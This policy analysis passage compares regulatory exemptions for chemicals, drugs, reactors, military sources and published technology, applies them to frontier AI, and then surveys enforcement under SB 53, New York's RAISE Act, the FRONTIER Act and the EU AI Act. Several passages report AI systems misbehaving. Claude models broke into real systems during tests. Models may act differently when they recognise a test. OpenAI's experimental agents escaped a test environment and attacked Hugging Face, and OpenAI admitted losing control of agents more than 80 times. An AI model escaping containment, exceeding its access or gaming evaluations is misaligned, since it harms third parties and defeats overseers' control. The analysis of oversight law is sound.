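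Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that wants to make a new chemical must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance, so that the agency can assess the risks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) removes this duty if the company makes the chemical "only in small quantities solely for research and development". The company must have a technically qualified person use the chemical or directly supervise its use, and must warn the people who work with the chemical of any health risk it has reason to suspect.

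"Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs, so there is no fixed limit. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the company decides for itself whether it qualifies and does not have to apply. It must review the health information it already has, such as reports of bad reactions, but it doesn't have to run new tests. A laboratory that handles every unknown chemical cautiously can skip this review if it sends the chemical only to laboratories that do the same. The company must keep records that EPA can inspect.

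The exemption has no end date, but the company generally loses it if any amount of the chemical goes to a commercial use other than research. The company may still burn leftovers as fuel or turn them into other chemicals for sale without losing the exemption.

Universities and other non-profit laboratories get a separate and broader exemption for non-commercial research. It does not apply if the work is "for eventual commercial purposes", so a university that develops a coating for a corporate sponsor has to meet the same conditions as a company.

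TSCA also covers genetically engineered microbes, and the rules for testing them outdoors are stricter. A company normally needs EPA's review before it starts a test. A rule reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, exempts a few listed microbes from this review if the company first sends EPA a signed certification that includes the test's location. The rules are presumably stricter because an escaped microbe can multiply, rather than becoming diluted as it spreads like a spilled chemical.

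### Research chemicals in Europe

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register substances that they make or import in quantities of one tonne or more a year. Scientific research below one tonne a year is also exempt from REACH's bans and its special permit requirements for hazardous substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017). The researcher must work under controlled conditions but doesn't have to notify anyone. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, still apply.

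A company that wants to test a new production process at full scale needs more than one tonne of a substance. Article 9 of REACH, *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), therefore exempts such research from registration for five years. The company must tell ECHA who it is, what the substance is and how much it expects to make. It must also provide a list of customers, and it may work only with those customers. If ECHA doesn't respond, the company can start after two weeks.

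ECHA can ask for more information and impose conditions, such as requiring that only the listed customers' trained staff handle the substance, that none of it reaches the public, and that the company collects any that is left when the exemption ends. A company that needs longer than five years must submit a research programme to justify an extension, according to ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022). Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU, as HSE's *UK REACH exemption for the purposes of Product and Process Orientated Research* explains.

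The EU regulates the development of chemicals much more strictly than the development of AI. A company developing an AI product is exempt until release and does not have to notify anyone, while a company developing a new paint additive by the tonne has to register it or tell ECHA what it is doing.

### Drug trials and research reactors

American law forbids companies to ship a new drug between states until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Every clinical trial of an unapproved drug therefore technically takes place under a research exemption, which the company has to request. The application must include the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The company can begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

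Many duties remain during the trial. Participants must give informed consent, and an independent ethics committee must approve the trial and review it at least once a year. If a participant dies from an unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. The FDA can stop the trial at any time. By contrast, a company that tests a drug only in test tubes or laboratory animals mainly has to label it as unfit for human use and keep records.

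The difference makes sense because a drug is often most dangerous in its first human trial. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, all within about two hours. The men suffered organ failure within hours, although animal tests had shown no such danger and the British regulator had cleared the trial. European guidance now advises waiting after the first volunteer's dose before giving anyone else the drug.

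A university that wants to run a research reactor must get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a power company must for its reactors. But the Atomic Energy Act directs the Commission to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors as it needs to protect public health and national security while allowing diverse research. The university must still analyse possible accidents, guard its fuel and report safety problems. The Commission inspects it every year or two, whereas a power station has inspectors on site permanently.

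A rule that took effect in January 2025 removed the expiry date from most research reactor licences. Operators must instead update their safety analysis every five years. The lighter treatment is reasonable mainly because these reactors are small. The largest at an American university, in Missouri, produces 10 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a typical power station reactor, so it contains far less radioactive material that could escape.

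### Air pollution from military bases

American military bases must generally obey air pollution law just as private companies do. The Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a particular source of pollution, such as a base's power plant, if this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". The exemption lasts at most one year, and the President must make a new decision to renew it. He can't waive the standards for newly built sources, or excuse an agency because it lacks the money to comply, unless he asked Congress for that money and Congress refused.

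A federal agency that wants an exemption from pollution control standards has to ask the President through his budget office, according to an executive order reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Federal Compliance With Pollution Control Standards*. Any requirement he doesn't waive still applies. The President can also exempt whole classes of "uniquely military" equipment, such as fighter aircraft, but he must reconsider the need for these exemptions every three years.

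The Act originally required the President to report every exemption to Congress each January, with reasons. That text is still in the Act, but a later law ended the requirement in May 2000, which removed the only regular outside check on the exemption.

Other pollution laws follow the same model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002). Under one of these laws, yearly renewal of an exemption became routine. In the 1990s, workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada (Area 51), sued over the burning of toxic waste. In 1995, President Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require the disclosure of classified information, and he and his successor renewed the exemption year after year.

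"National security" can also be interpreted broadly. A separate provision on hazardous air pollutants allows two-year exemptions if the technology to comply isn't available and an exemption would serve national security. In 2025, President Trump used it to exempt dozens of privately owned coal power plants.

### National security and endangered species

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to approve projects that are likely to wipe out a protected species. A committee of senior officials can grant exemptions, normally after studying the alternatives and the public benefits. Under section 7(j), however, the committee has to grant one whenever the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires it.

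On 31 March 2026 the committee exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico in this way, for as long as the activity continues. Its order, in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), says the Act's usual standards for exemptions don't apply once the Secretary has made a finding. The Secretary's main reason was that environmental groups' lawsuits might halt drilling, which would threaten the military's oil supply. Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* reports that he acknowledged drilling did not face a halt at the time.

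The order keeps existing protective measures in place, including steps to stop ships hitting Rice's whales. But Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) doubts that anyone can enforce them, because the order waived the requirements they came from. Courts are the only outside check. Environmental groups filed three challenges in Washington, arguing among other things that the finding was arbitrary and the exemption too broad. In June a federal judge dismissed a separate lawsuit over the government's analysis of the risk to Gulf species, because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026).

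Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act shows that the design of a national security exemption matters a great deal. Like the Clean Air Act, it lets one person make the decision. But a Clean Air Act exemption for a military base expires unless the President renews it, whereas the Gulf exemption stays in force until someone succeeds in ending it.

### Chemicals and armies

REACH leaves defence exemptions to the EU's member states. It has allowed them "in specific cases for certain substances" where necessary for defence, so a defence ministry had to justify each one. An amendment that the Council of the EU adopted on 9 October 2026 deletes the words "in specific cases for certain substances". The agreed text in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets states exempt substances "where necessary in the interests of defence". The amendment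 takes effect 20 days after publication, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry* (2026).

The change lets a state exempt a whole group of chemicals at once. A recital says that exemptions should be allowed only where justified, but each state judges its own justification. The European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* records that its committees had wanted a stricter test, "demonstrably necessary and proportionate". REACH sets no time limit and doesn't specify which duties remain, so the state decides both.

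Treaties can prevent this kind of broadening. The EU can't create its own defence exemptions for the long-lasting pollutants listed in the Stockholm Convention, so the Council's text advises governments to raise military needs before a chemical is listed, because afterwards is too late.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, since its main purpose is to bind armies. It builds the exemption into its definition of a chemical weapon, which covers every toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and some military uses, such as fuelling rockets. A government may therefore hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not 50 tonnes.

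A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. It must declare the facilities that make them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects those facilities. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare anything. This exemption doesn't cover protective work, so a military laboratory has more duties here than a civilian one.

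The Convention doesn't always work. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Members can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none had done so by 2025. Even so, the treaty gave inspectors a legal basis to investigate a country's armed forces, which it would not have done if it had exempted the military.

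### Published technology and export controls

American export rules restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They don't apply to most technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A company that would need a licence to email a technical design to a customer in China can usually put the same design on its public website without one. The company decides for itself whether the rules apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, can only object afterwards.

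The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them. The research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have agreed to keep the results secret for commercial or national security reasons. Company research can qualify as easily as university research. The exemption doesn't apply if a sponsor can veto publication, but a sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets. The exemption covers only knowledge and software, so a professor who builds a sensitive laser may still need a licence to ship it.

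In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption software much like exports of weapons, and programmers fought the controls in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Today anyone can publish encryption source code on the internet, but publishers of code that uses non-standard cryptography must email its internet address to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the National Security Agency. This takes a few minutes and doesn't delay publication.

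Publication doesn't always end export controls. Since 2020, the export rules have covered files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun, even after someone posts them online. Someone with a suitable machine can make a gun from one of these files without the skill needed to follow a gunsmithing textbook.

BIS applied the publication exemption to AI in January 2025, when it required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a model's unpublished weights to a laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

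### Open-source software in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely and fix security flaws for years after sale. Volunteers who write free software without selling it are exempt. The Act also creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Lawmakers had in mind organisations like the Eclipse Foundation, which supports widely used programming tools.

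A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that the steward helps to develop the software. It doesn't have to guarantee that the software is secure, and regulators can't fine it. These duties begin in December 2027 and last for as long as the organisation remains a steward.

Companies that put free software into their own products bear most of the remaining responsibility. A carmaker that uses a free program in its dashboard must check that the program is safe enough and fix flaws in the product. It must also report any flaw it finds to whoever maintains the program.

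### The exemptions side by side

| Exemption | Who decides | Main condition | How long | Duties that remain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, company research | The company | Small quantities, only for research | No limit | Warn of risks and keep records | EPA, afterwards |
| REACH, under one tonne | The researcher | Scientific research under controlled conditions | No limit | Other laws, such as workplace safety | National inspectors |
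| REACH, process research | The company, after notifying ECHA | Listed customers and limited quantities | Five years, extendable | Any conditions that ECHA imposes | ECHA and national inspectors |
| US drug trials | FDA | Evidence that the trial is safe enough | Until the trial ends or FDA stops it | Consent, ethical review, reports of harm | FDA and an ethics committee |
| US research reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A licence | Usually no expiry | Safety, security and reporting | The Commission's inspectors |
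| Clean Air Act | The President | Paramount national interest | One year, renewable | Everything the President hasn't waived | No regular check since 2000 |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Secretary of Defense | A national security finding | No limit | Those in the committee's order | Courts |
| REACH, defence | Each member state | Necessary for defence | The state decides | The state decides | The state itself |
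| Chemical Weapons Convention | Each member state, within the treaty's definitions | A permitted purpose and a suitable quantity | While both conditions hold | Declarations and inspections, above set quantities | International inspectors |
| Published technology | The publisher | Available without restrictions | While it stays public | None under most export rules | BIS, afterwards |
| Fundamental research | The researcher | Intention to publish, no secrecy agreement | While both conditions hold | None for the results | BIS, afterwards |
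| Encryption source code | The publisher | Publicly available | While it stays public | An email for non-standard cryptography | BIS and the National Security Agency |
| Open-source stewards | The Act's definition | Sustained support for free software | While the organisation is a steward | Security policy, cooperation and some reports | Regulators, who can't issue fines |

### Which research exemptions could work for AI?

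Quantity limits would not work for AI models. A gram of a toxic chemical can poison only so many people, so a law can safely set looser requirements for a laboratory that makes very little. Model weights are a file, so someone who steals a single copy can make a thousand more the same day and is limited only by the computers available to run them. The computing thresholds in AI laws measure how much computing went into making a model, not how many copies exist, so they are closer to a rough measure of a chemical's toxicity than to REACH's one-tonne limit.

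REACH's five-year exemption for process research looks more useful, because it depends on notification and a list of recipients. New York could require a university to notify the state before it trains a frontier model, name everyone who will receive the weights, and explain how it will protect the weights. The state could then have two weeks to ask questions or impose conditions. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, so the state would receive few notices.

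The weak point is the end of the project because, unlike a customer who returns a drum of chemicals, a partner who promises to delete a model may have kept a backup. It would be safer for partners to use the model on the university's computers and never receive the weights.

TSCA's rule on commercial use could also apply to AI. A university that sold access to its research model would lose the exemption for that model, including for copies it still used in research. But copying TSCA's exception for leftovers would be a mistake. Someone who turns a leftover chemical into a different one uses it up, whereas a company can train a commercial model on a research model's answers and still have the research model. The commercial model may also learn the research model's dangerous abilities. A sensible AI rule would treat such training as a commercial use of the research model.

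The rules for research reactors are a poor precedent for frontier AI. Research reactors are regulated lightly because they are much smaller than commercial ones, while an AI company's research model may be more capable than anything it sells. "Minimum regulation" makes sense for small academic models, but the American laws already don't cover those.

Drug trials are the closest match to AI research, because in both the research itself can do harm, as when Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests. A law based on drug trials would require a developer to submit its test results and precautions to a regulator, then wait 30 days for any objection, before using a new frontier model extensively inside the company. It could also require the developer to start with a few users and limit the model's access to other computers, as a drug company starts with a few volunteers.

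There are two serious objections to this. First, the FDA has decades of experience relating animal results to human ones, while tests of AI models are new and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A regulator might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Second, a 30-day wait is a bigger burden when developers release new models every few months. But only a handful of developers would have to wait, and they could keep working with their older models. The first objection seems stronger. It is a reason to begin by requiring developers to notify the regulator and letting the regulator stop the work, without treating the regulator's silence as proof of safety.

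Consent can't protect the public from AI experiments the way it protects volunteers in a drug trial, who know about the risk and can refuse it. The people whose hospital or bank an escaped model might attack have never heard of the experiment, so a regulator would have to protect their interests.

### Which military and publication exemptions could work?

The Clean Air Act's exemption for a named source would transfer easily to AI because it doesn't depend on the physical nature of pollution. Congress could apply AI safety duties to military models and let the President exempt a particular model for a year. Judging by Groom Lake, presidents would renew these exemptions without much thought. Congress should therefore require a confidential report on each exemption to its intelligence and armed services committees, and should not let that requirement lapse as the Clean Air Act's did. Congress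 should avoid the design of section 7(j), which would let a defence secretary exempt the whole AI industry indefinitely by finding that safety lawsuits slow it down.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose and quantity is harder to copy for AI. Fifty tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly be for testing gas masks, but inspectors can't tell from a model's weights whether it will be used to help design a vaccine or a virus. A country could also hide a finished model on a drive, but training one is much harder to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months. A treaty could require countries to declare their largest data centres, including military ones, and admit inspectors to them. This would help to verify limits on new training, but not a ban on using existing models.

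The export exemption for published technology is based on the assumption that readers still need skill and equipment to use what they learn. This is true of most scientific papers, including papers about AI. A model's weights are more like computer files for making guns, because someone with the right computer can run them without understanding how they work. The 2025 exemption for published weights was therefore hard to justify as a permanent rule, although it made more sense when the best open-weight models were much weaker.

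As a modest alternative based on the email rule for encryption, a developer could send a regulator its test results a few weeks before publishing a frontier model's weights. Unlike the encryption notice, this one would have to come before publication, because notice given at release is too late to prevent anything. An American developer might argue that the delay violates the First Amendment. *Junger* gives that argument some support, but nobody reads weights to learn from them, as programmers do with source code. The law is unsettled, and a short notice period would be easier to defend than a licence.

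The Cyber Resilience Act's rules for open-source stewards would suit organisations that host or maintain modest open-weight models. These organisations could keep a security policy and report serious misuse without risking a fine, while companies that build the models into products would take on the heavier duties. But the Act relies on someone usually being able to fix a software flaw and send users an update. People who downloaded a model to misuse it would not install an update that removes a dangerous ability, so a steward's lighter duties would not suit a model with such an ability.

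## Who may enforce the AI laws themselves

The power to enforce AI safety laws belongs mainly to attorneys general in the United States and to the European Commission in the EU. None of these laws lets an ordinary person sue a developer for failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident. The main private claim belongs to employees whose employer punishes them for reporting a danger.

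### The enforcement clauses in three states

SB 53's penalty clause, section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, provides for collecting the penalty in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". The clause doesn't mention compensation or injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), and it doesn't rule out a private right of action.

A court would probably reject a private plaintiff's argument that the legislature restricted one remedy and left the others open to everyone. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a statute lets private people sue only if the legislature intended it to, and it refused to let a card dealer sue under a law about tips. The clause's silence on other remedies is more useful to the Attorney General, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break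 other laws and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against them.

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, nothing in New York's RAISE Act shall "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" for violations. The Illinois Act likewise provides that nothing in it shall "establish a private right of action associated with violations of this Act", and only the Attorney General may bring actions for the civil penalty.

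These clauses don't stop people from suing under other laws. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, for example. The Illinois Act preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk, which suggests that the drafters expected lawsuits over such harm.

All three states' penalties apply only to large developers, and only to listed failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or not following the company's own framework. Illinois also lists not having an audit. None of the lists includes retaliation against a whistleblower.

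Illinois also gives its emergency management agency a small role. If a company operates without filing a yearly disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, the agency can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day.

### Federal and state attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, would let the U.S. Attorney General sue any frontier developer, large or small, for a civil penalty and an injunction. State attorneys general could do the same once they opted in to receive developers' confidential reports. Most states would have good reason to opt in, because the bill would stop them from imposing their own duties on the same subjects.

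If Illinois's Attorney General wanted to sue a company for hiding a loss of control, the state would first have to send the complaint to the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If there was no time to do that before filing, it could notify them on the day it filed. The US Attorney General could then intervene in the case, argue any issue in it and appeal.

The US Attorney General could also file a separate federal case over the same violation. Illinois's case would then pause until the federal one ended, except for any violations the federal case left out. If the federal government sued first, Illinois couldn't sue over the same violations until that case ended.

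A paused state case resumes only if a court dismisses the federal one "without a binding resolution on the merits". This could let a weak settlement end a strong state case. If Illinois's case were paused and the US Attorney General settled the federal one for $50,000, agreeing never to sue over the violation again, the company would argue that the settlement was a binding resolution. Illinois would reply that no court had decided whether the company broke the law. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting a state continue its case after any settlement it hadn't joined.

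The bill doesn't mention private lawsuits against developers for breaking its rules. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts allow such lawsuits only if Congress intended them, so private parties almost certainly couldn't sue developers under this bill.

The bill creates one private claim, against the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. Anyone seriously physically injured in a catastrophe, or the family of anyone killed, could sue the assessor for wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand the assessor's documents until the assessor had a chance to seek dismissal. An assessor that had followed its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance would win automatically. Licensed assessors would be immune from all other claims over a catastrophe involving a model they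 had assessed.

### What a late safety framework could cost

The maximum penalties differ mainly because the laws count violations differently. The table shows the most a large developer could owe for publishing its safety framework 30 days late.

| Law | How it counts violations | Maximum for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Per violation, with no daily count | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Per violation, with a higher limit after the first | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
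| SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York, but the duty begins only in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Each day is a separate violation | $30 million |
| EU AI Act | No daily count; the limit depends on turnover | No exact equivalent |

The EU AI Act requires a company to publish a summary of its training data, but not a safety framework. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. Publishing the summary a month late would presumably bring a much smaller fine, because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

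The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer in California, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Once such a company is about a day late, a state penalty gives it little further reason to hurry.

In New York and Illinois, it is also unclear how penalties apply to repeated violations. Suppose a large developer released five models without transparency reports. California could seek up to $5 million. New York's limit would depend on the word "subsequent," which can be read two ways. The state could seek up to $13 million if a "subsequent" violation is any later one, but only $5 million if the higher limit applies only after a court has already found a violation.

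The FRONTIER Act's daily count may be too harsh for small developers. A start-up that published a transparency report 30 days late would face the same maximum penalty as the largest companies, $30 million, but no penalty under the state laws. A court could choose a much lower figure, but the bill contains no guidance on how to set it.

The federal bill is also more lenient about false statements. It penalizes them only in certain documents that developers must publish or file: transparency reports, large developers' registration statements, and the very largest developers' responses to their assessors. For transparency reports, the penalty applies only if the developer knew the statement was false. The state laws also cover materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk made elsewhere, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. If a chief executive misled a journalist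 about a model's dangers, the company could owe a penalty in California but not under these federal provisions.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could restrict a model's development and its use inside the company, as well as its release. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the restricted activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

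The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and the facts behind it. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time.

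The timetable can leave the Secretary only five days to issue a final order after a hearing. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on 10 April and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. If the Secretary has not issued a final order by then, a new provisional order requires materially different facts.

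The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that favours the government. No court can review a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order that lapsed before any judge considered it. That is a heavy loss, but earlier review could let a company delay an order while the danger grew.

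A company that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years. Only the US Attorney General could bring the civil case.

The bill gives outsiders no comparable way to challenge a refusal to act. The Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. If a licensed assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to reply. Members of the public may report incidents, but the Under Secretary may choose not to review them. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts also presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

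Congress might also never learn that the Secretary rejected an assessor's referral, because the bill requires the Secretary to report orders but not rejections. A simple improvement would be to require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing and send Congress a copy.

Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that takes a different approach, and Politico published it in October 2026. The government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This would protect developers better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it would be slower in an emergency because the government would have to prove its case first. The FRONTIER Act's order of events seems better suited to an imminent risk, provided the 45-day limit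 stays.

### Enforcement in the European Union

The Commission enforces the EU duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider that gives it false information or refuses it access to the model.

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, such as those for hiring software. Fines under these rules can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other violations.

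Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant national authority. The complainant doesn't have to show personal harm, so a person worried about a future catastrophe could complain. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, or to appeal if the authority does nothing.

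Article 85 also works poorly for complaints about general-purpose models, because the national authorities that receive the complaints don't supervise those models. Under a separate provision, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangerous models, but ordinary people have neither right. However, if a company offers a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office can supervise the chatbot too, so a complaint about the chatbot might lead the office to examine the model.

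Consumer organisations may have a stronger option. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws they can enforce under the EU's directive on representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many consumers. The directive covers violations that "harm or may harm" consumers' collective interests, and an organisation seeking an injunction doesn't have to prove anyone has lost money or suffered damage. In principle, a consumer organisation could ask a court to order a company to assess a popular model's risks before anything went wrong.

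A developer would have a serious objection, because Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The organisation could answer that Article 110 covers the whole Act and that Article 88 only divides the work between public authorities. The organisation's reading seems slightly better, since lawmakers could easily have excluded those rules from Article 110. But the organisation would still have to show that the violation might harm consumers, which would be hard for a model that a company used only internally. It would also need a member state's approval to bring such cases, and a charity that works only on AI safety might not qualify.

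### Whistleblowers' lawsuits

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers. In California and Illinois, the term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but not a salesperson who overhears the results.

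To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The section, which FindLaw reprints, protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to a journalist.

Suppose a company fires a researcher after she tells the Attorney General that it skipped a test its framework requires. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask for a temporary injunction if she shows reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't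 suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees, and she keeps any other remedies under California law.

The salesperson also has some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of the law to the government. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of its own rules.

Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation but not its list of remedies. The legislature instead amended the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An Illinois employee would therefore sue under that Act, which avoids any argument that the case is blocked because the AI law denies a private right of action. New York employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

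The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, and it might weaken the one in California's SB 53. The protection itself would probably survive, because the Act's ban on new state duties concerns disclosure and reporting by developers, not by their employees. But the ban would make much of SB 53 unenforceable, so employees might gain little by reporting violations of it, though they could still report a specific and substantial danger. Congress should add its own whistleblower protection, because the federal regulator would depend on the same employees.

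The EU protects more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of the Act, and the directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

A whistleblower's lawsuit can save a job, but it doesn't make the model safer. In the example, the court could order the company to reinstate the researcher without ordering it to run the missing test. Only the Attorney General could act on the missing test.

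### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 is the only American AI safety law already in force. In an early test of the law in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive had said that this was the company's first model to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said the company hadn't put these safeguards in place.

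OpenAI replied that its framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

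The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. A court would have to interpret a plan the defendant wrote, so a developer with a vague plan would be harder to penalise than one with a precise one. The Midas Project also had no way to force a decision. It couldn't sue, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A more serious incident followed in July. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In an August letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026), whose state has no AI safety law of its own, criticised the company for failing to check that the environment was isolated.

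California opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that the Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers.

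California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The case could also affect other companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models only with written instructions (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

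The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, probably for several reasons. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have injured nobody, so it was probably not a reportable incident under SB 53. The experimental models may also have been below the computing threshold, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has suggested. And the state wants an injunction, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for. The California Department of Justice does allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which could violate SB 53 if the policies were part of the company's published framework and the models were large enough.

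OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of these incidents involved frontier models and OpenAI reported each one ten days late, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act would be $800 million.

Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, and that the state's attorney general called it the first such lawsuit by a state. So far, the largest public cases against AI developers have relied on general laws.

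### Should only public authorities enforce these laws?

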